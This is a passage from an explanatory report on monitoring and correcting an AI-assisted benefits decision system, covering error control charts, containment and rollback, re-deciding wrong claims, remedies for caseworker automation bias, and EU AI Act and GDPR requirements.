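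Charts also need correcting for multiple cohorts. Suppose the 20 cohorts come from five attributes with four values each. Every claim in the monthly sample of 600 then adds a point to five charts, so the charts receive 36,000 points a year and raise about 9 to 12 false alarms. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 7 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, or roughly one every two years. However, the charts then respond more slowly, needing about 56 labelled claims to raise an alarm at an error rate of 24% and 339 at 10%.

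The office can also chart how well its caseworkers catch planted errors. If they normally miss 20% and the office wants to detect a rise to 45%, each miss adds 0.811 to the running total and each catch subtracts 0.375. At a miss rate of 45%, the total reaches 4 after about 25 planted errors, which takes less than two weeks at 60 a month.

### Monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests

Dolin and colleagues want clinical monitoring to be a planned series of tests with known error rates, because they find current practice manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a 2024 review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after launch. That review studied gaps in reporting, so some makers may have plans that their public documents leave out. Their series runs as follows:

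1. Test whether the data have changed since launch.
2. If they have, test whether performance has got worse. One test looks for a fall larger than a tolerated margin, and another checks whether performance is below a fixed minimum.
3. If it has, search for the subgroup, above some minimum size, where performance fell most.
4. Collect labels from that subgroup and recalibrate the model.

An organisation needs both tests in step 2. If accuracy slips by one point a year and the office resets its baseline every January, a test that allows a two-point drop from the baseline never raises an alarm, but a fixed minimum of 90% eventually does. A cohort with 85% accuracy from the first day also fails only the fixed minimum.

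They add a test for failures that an average hides. It marks each recommendation as right or wrong and checks whether the combined pattern of case features and correctness has changed. The test is meant for cases like the benefits office's month 4. It still needs labels, and Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on data with many features need larger samples.

It is risky to move to step 2 only if step 1 finds a change. The new reader added errors to only about 1% of all claims, and a test on all the inputs together could easily miss a change that small. The office would then never reach step 2. It would be safer to run the performance tests every month, whatever the data test finds.

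Dolin and colleagues also consider models that keep updating themselves as new data arrive, but object that these need frequent labels and that their versions are hard to track. An office using such a model might also have no stable earlier version to return to after a failure. Dolin and colleagues' own proposal has no test for reviewers.

### Containing the failure

The office should decide in advance who receives an alarm, how quickly they must respond and what they may do without asking permission. When the chart for self-employed claims triggers an alarm, the office should first stop more wrong decisions from going out, even before anyone knows the cause. It can pause the software or send only the affected cohort to unaided decision, where caseworkers work from the original documents and see neither the recommendation nor the extracted income.

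Containing one cohort takes fairly little staff time. If an unaided decision on a self-employed claim takes 40 minutes instead of the current 9, the office needs about 60 extra hours a week. In month 4, about 21 self-employed claimants a week received a wrong final decision. An office can therefore justify containing a small cohort on weak evidence and resume normal processing if the alarm turns out to be false. A full pause makes more sense when nobody knows which claims are affected.

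Having caseworkers decide without recommendations is a stopgap, because people make mistakes too. In the office's test, caseworkers without a recommendation decided 85% of the planted files correctly. Even though those files were harder than average, unaided caseworkers would be unlikely to match the final error rate of 1.5% in month 1.

It also requires staff who can still do the job. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on US public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, say that agency staff must be able to switch efficiently to a human-only process if a system stops working as intended. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming people eligible when a lack of oversight delays decisions. At the benefits office, where 70% of self-employed claimants are entitled, that would mean paying about 150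 people a month who aren't entitled. The office would have to decide beforehand whether it would ever reclaim the money, since people on low incomes may have spent it.

### Rolling back

Once the office has traced the failure to the reader, it can restore the old version, but the earlier replay of month 1's claims shows that restoring it for everybody would be a mistake.

| Which reader processes the claims | Wrong, self-employed | Wrong, all others | Total |
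|---|---|---|---|
| New reader for everyone | 105 | 380 | 485 |
| Old reader for everyone | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Old reader for the self-employed, new reader for others | 25 | 380 | 405 |

The third option is the best, though the office then has to maintain two readers and record which one handled each claim. The rule for sending claims to the old reader should also cover employees who upload invoices, since the new reader fails on invoices too.

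The office has to roll back some components together. If it has retrained its scoring model on the new reader's output, the old reader needs the old scoring model. The rules and the rent table must stay current, because restoring last year's income limit would cause new errors. The office can only restore a version that still runs, which is a reason to keep the previous one runnable for some months after every upgrade.

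After the rollback, the office resets the chart to zero and keeps labelling. If the total climbs again, the reader was not the only cause of the problem.

### Finding and re-deciding past cases

Rolling back doesn't correct wrong decisions that people have already received. The office can't wait for those people to appeal, since many never will, and its random sample will miss most of them. The EDPS notes in its September 2025 briefing on human oversight that sampling works after the fact and leaves people outside the sample exposed to unnoticed errors.

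The decision records make a full search possible. About 2,000 self-employed claims went through the new reader before the office acted, and one expert would need 667 hours to re-decide them all at 20 minutes each. Replay can narrow the search. In month 4, the two readers led to different recommendations on 110 of 500 claims, and the new reader was wrong on 100 of those. At the same rate, about 440 of the 2,000 claims would differ, and they would contain about 400 of the 480 wrong recommendations. Re-deciding those 440 would take 147 hours. The other 80 errors are spread over 1,560 claims, about the software's normal error rate of 5%.

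Experts should re-decide these claims blind, starting with refusals. Where a refusal was wrong, the office should pay what the person should have received from the original date and correct the claim in any data set that will train the next model.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say agencies should publish information about errors and send it to people who may be affected through mail, application portals and call centre staff. They report that Michigan's use of a faulty system to detect unemployment insurance fraud has led to $75 million of state liability.

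### Which remedies for weak review have evidence

Even with the old reader back, about 4.1% of final decisions for self-employed people would be wrong, compared with 1.5% in month 1, because caseworkers now check less. The evidence for the usual remedies varies widely in quality.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide before they see the recommendation | Experimental | Takes time; no test in a benefits office |
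| Rewritten guidelines | One before-and-after study in a running system | No comparison group |
| Lower caseload | Mostly field observation | Other things changed as well |
| Rotating reviewers | A general principle | No measured effect on errors |

**Deciding first.** Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues as evidence that wrong advice has less influence on people who have already made their own judgement. This fits the results for the pathologists and cadets, who also answered before seeing the AI's advice and rarely switched to a wrong answer. The EDPS suggests the same order for work that isn't urgent, and adds that recording both decisions helps detect automation bias.

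Having caseworkers decide before they see the software's recommendation uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. The office could require this only for invoice claims and a random tenth of the others. It would have to prevent caseworkers from opening the recommendation early and check that their first answers aren't hasty guesses.

The evidence for rewriting guidelines is that Duolingo's proctors rejected more of the fake cheating alerts after their guidelines were changed, though other things had changed too. Rewriting a guideline takes little work, and it probably helps most when the old text was part of the problem, as it was at Duolingo.

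**Lower caseload.** The EDPS says organisations should give reviewers enough time, and cites a 2017 aviation paper for the claim that time pressure worsens automation bias. The study of code review at a software company fits this, since reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as their load grew. The only controlled comparison, the pathologists' countdown, gives less clear support because the countdown affected only the size of their mistakes. A caseworker with fewer claims might also spend the extra time on something other than opening invoices.

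**Rotation.** The EDPS lists rotation among principles for institutions that assume people can fail. The idea is that auditors or review panels with fixed terms are less likely to side with the organisation they check. This argument is about impartiality and doesn't bear on whether a tired caseworker notices a doubled income. Moving caseworkers to new types of claim could even do harm if it replaced experienced people with beginners.

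The EDPS also covers adding a second reviewer, who either checks the first person's decision or decides separately. If two caseworkers each caught 55% of errors independently, together they would catch 80%. For self-employed claims, where each catches 23%, they would catch 41%. Real gains would be smaller because both caseworkers see the same wrong income on the screen.

Practice with known failures can also reduce automation bias, according to the EDPS. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The benefits office could give similar feedback on planted errors. It would then need a separate set of planted errors without feedback to measure the catch rate, since people may learn to recognise the practice cases.

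Explaining the software's reasoning is a less certain remedy. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations significantly lowered their accuracy.

These remedies will help little if reviewers think their employer wants something else. The EDPS describes a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

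### How reviewers game a target

When review is weak, setting a target override rate can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the manager knows that 5% of recommendations are wrong and tells caseworkers to override 5%. In month 4, they overrode 300 of 10,000 recommendations, 200 short of the target. The quickest way to reach it is to override claims where either answer looks defensible. If they pick these more or less at random from the 9,700 recommendations they accepted, about 5 of the new overrides will correct an error and 195 will create one. Wrong final decisions rise from 250 to 440, even though the override rate now matches the error rate and the lower bound on missed errors drops to zero.

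Time targets are even easier to meet, since a caseworker only has to leave a claim open. A minimum time per claim could also leave caseworkers less time for complicated accounts, because they would have to wait on simple payslip claims.

Pressure in the other direction is at least as common in the EDPS's examples. In Poland's employment service, some local managers discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding the software that sorted job seekers, because the managers feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, performance targets prioritized the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

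In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026), who researches decision-making, argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for reviewers to rely on the software. He reports that people in his experiments relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and afterwards were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

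The office can still use overrides and handling times as reasons to look more closely. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate when the override rate suddenly drops, and to avoid rewarding speed. If the office wants a performance target, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch is harder to fake, as long as nobody can tell which errors were planted.

### What EU law requires, and from when

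The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Four of its articles are directly relevant to this work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events (logs) over its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, through the design | People can oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it, and remain aware of automation bias |
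| 26 | Deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | Competent, trained reviewers with authority; monitoring; suspending use and reporting if the system presents a risk; keeping logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | A plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after launch |

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates cover deployers as well as providers (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

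It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 72. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which are defined in the postponed sections, so a provider is unlikely to have to comply with it before December 2027.

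Legal 500 also explains that a system already in use on the new date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An upgrade like the benefits office's new reader might count as such a change. Even without one, systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which the Act as adopted in 2024 set at 2 August 2030.

If the office had kept its logs only for the legal minimum of six months, the records from month 1 would have started to disappear in month 7, while it was still re-deciding claims. One change in the Omnibus helps with cohort tests. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), providers and deployers of all AI systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

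The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus on AI did not postpone it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. A caseworker's signature takes a decision outside the article only if the caseworker contributes enough to it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

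The EDPS similarly presumes that a decision is automated when reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. However, its briefing states that it offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption is advice on designing oversight. The briefing also doesn't specify how much reliance counts as heavy. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the Durham tool, that figure alone doesn't show whether officers relied on the recommendations or had good reason to agree with them. At the benefits office, the unopened income documents are stronger evidence of reliance than the approval rate.
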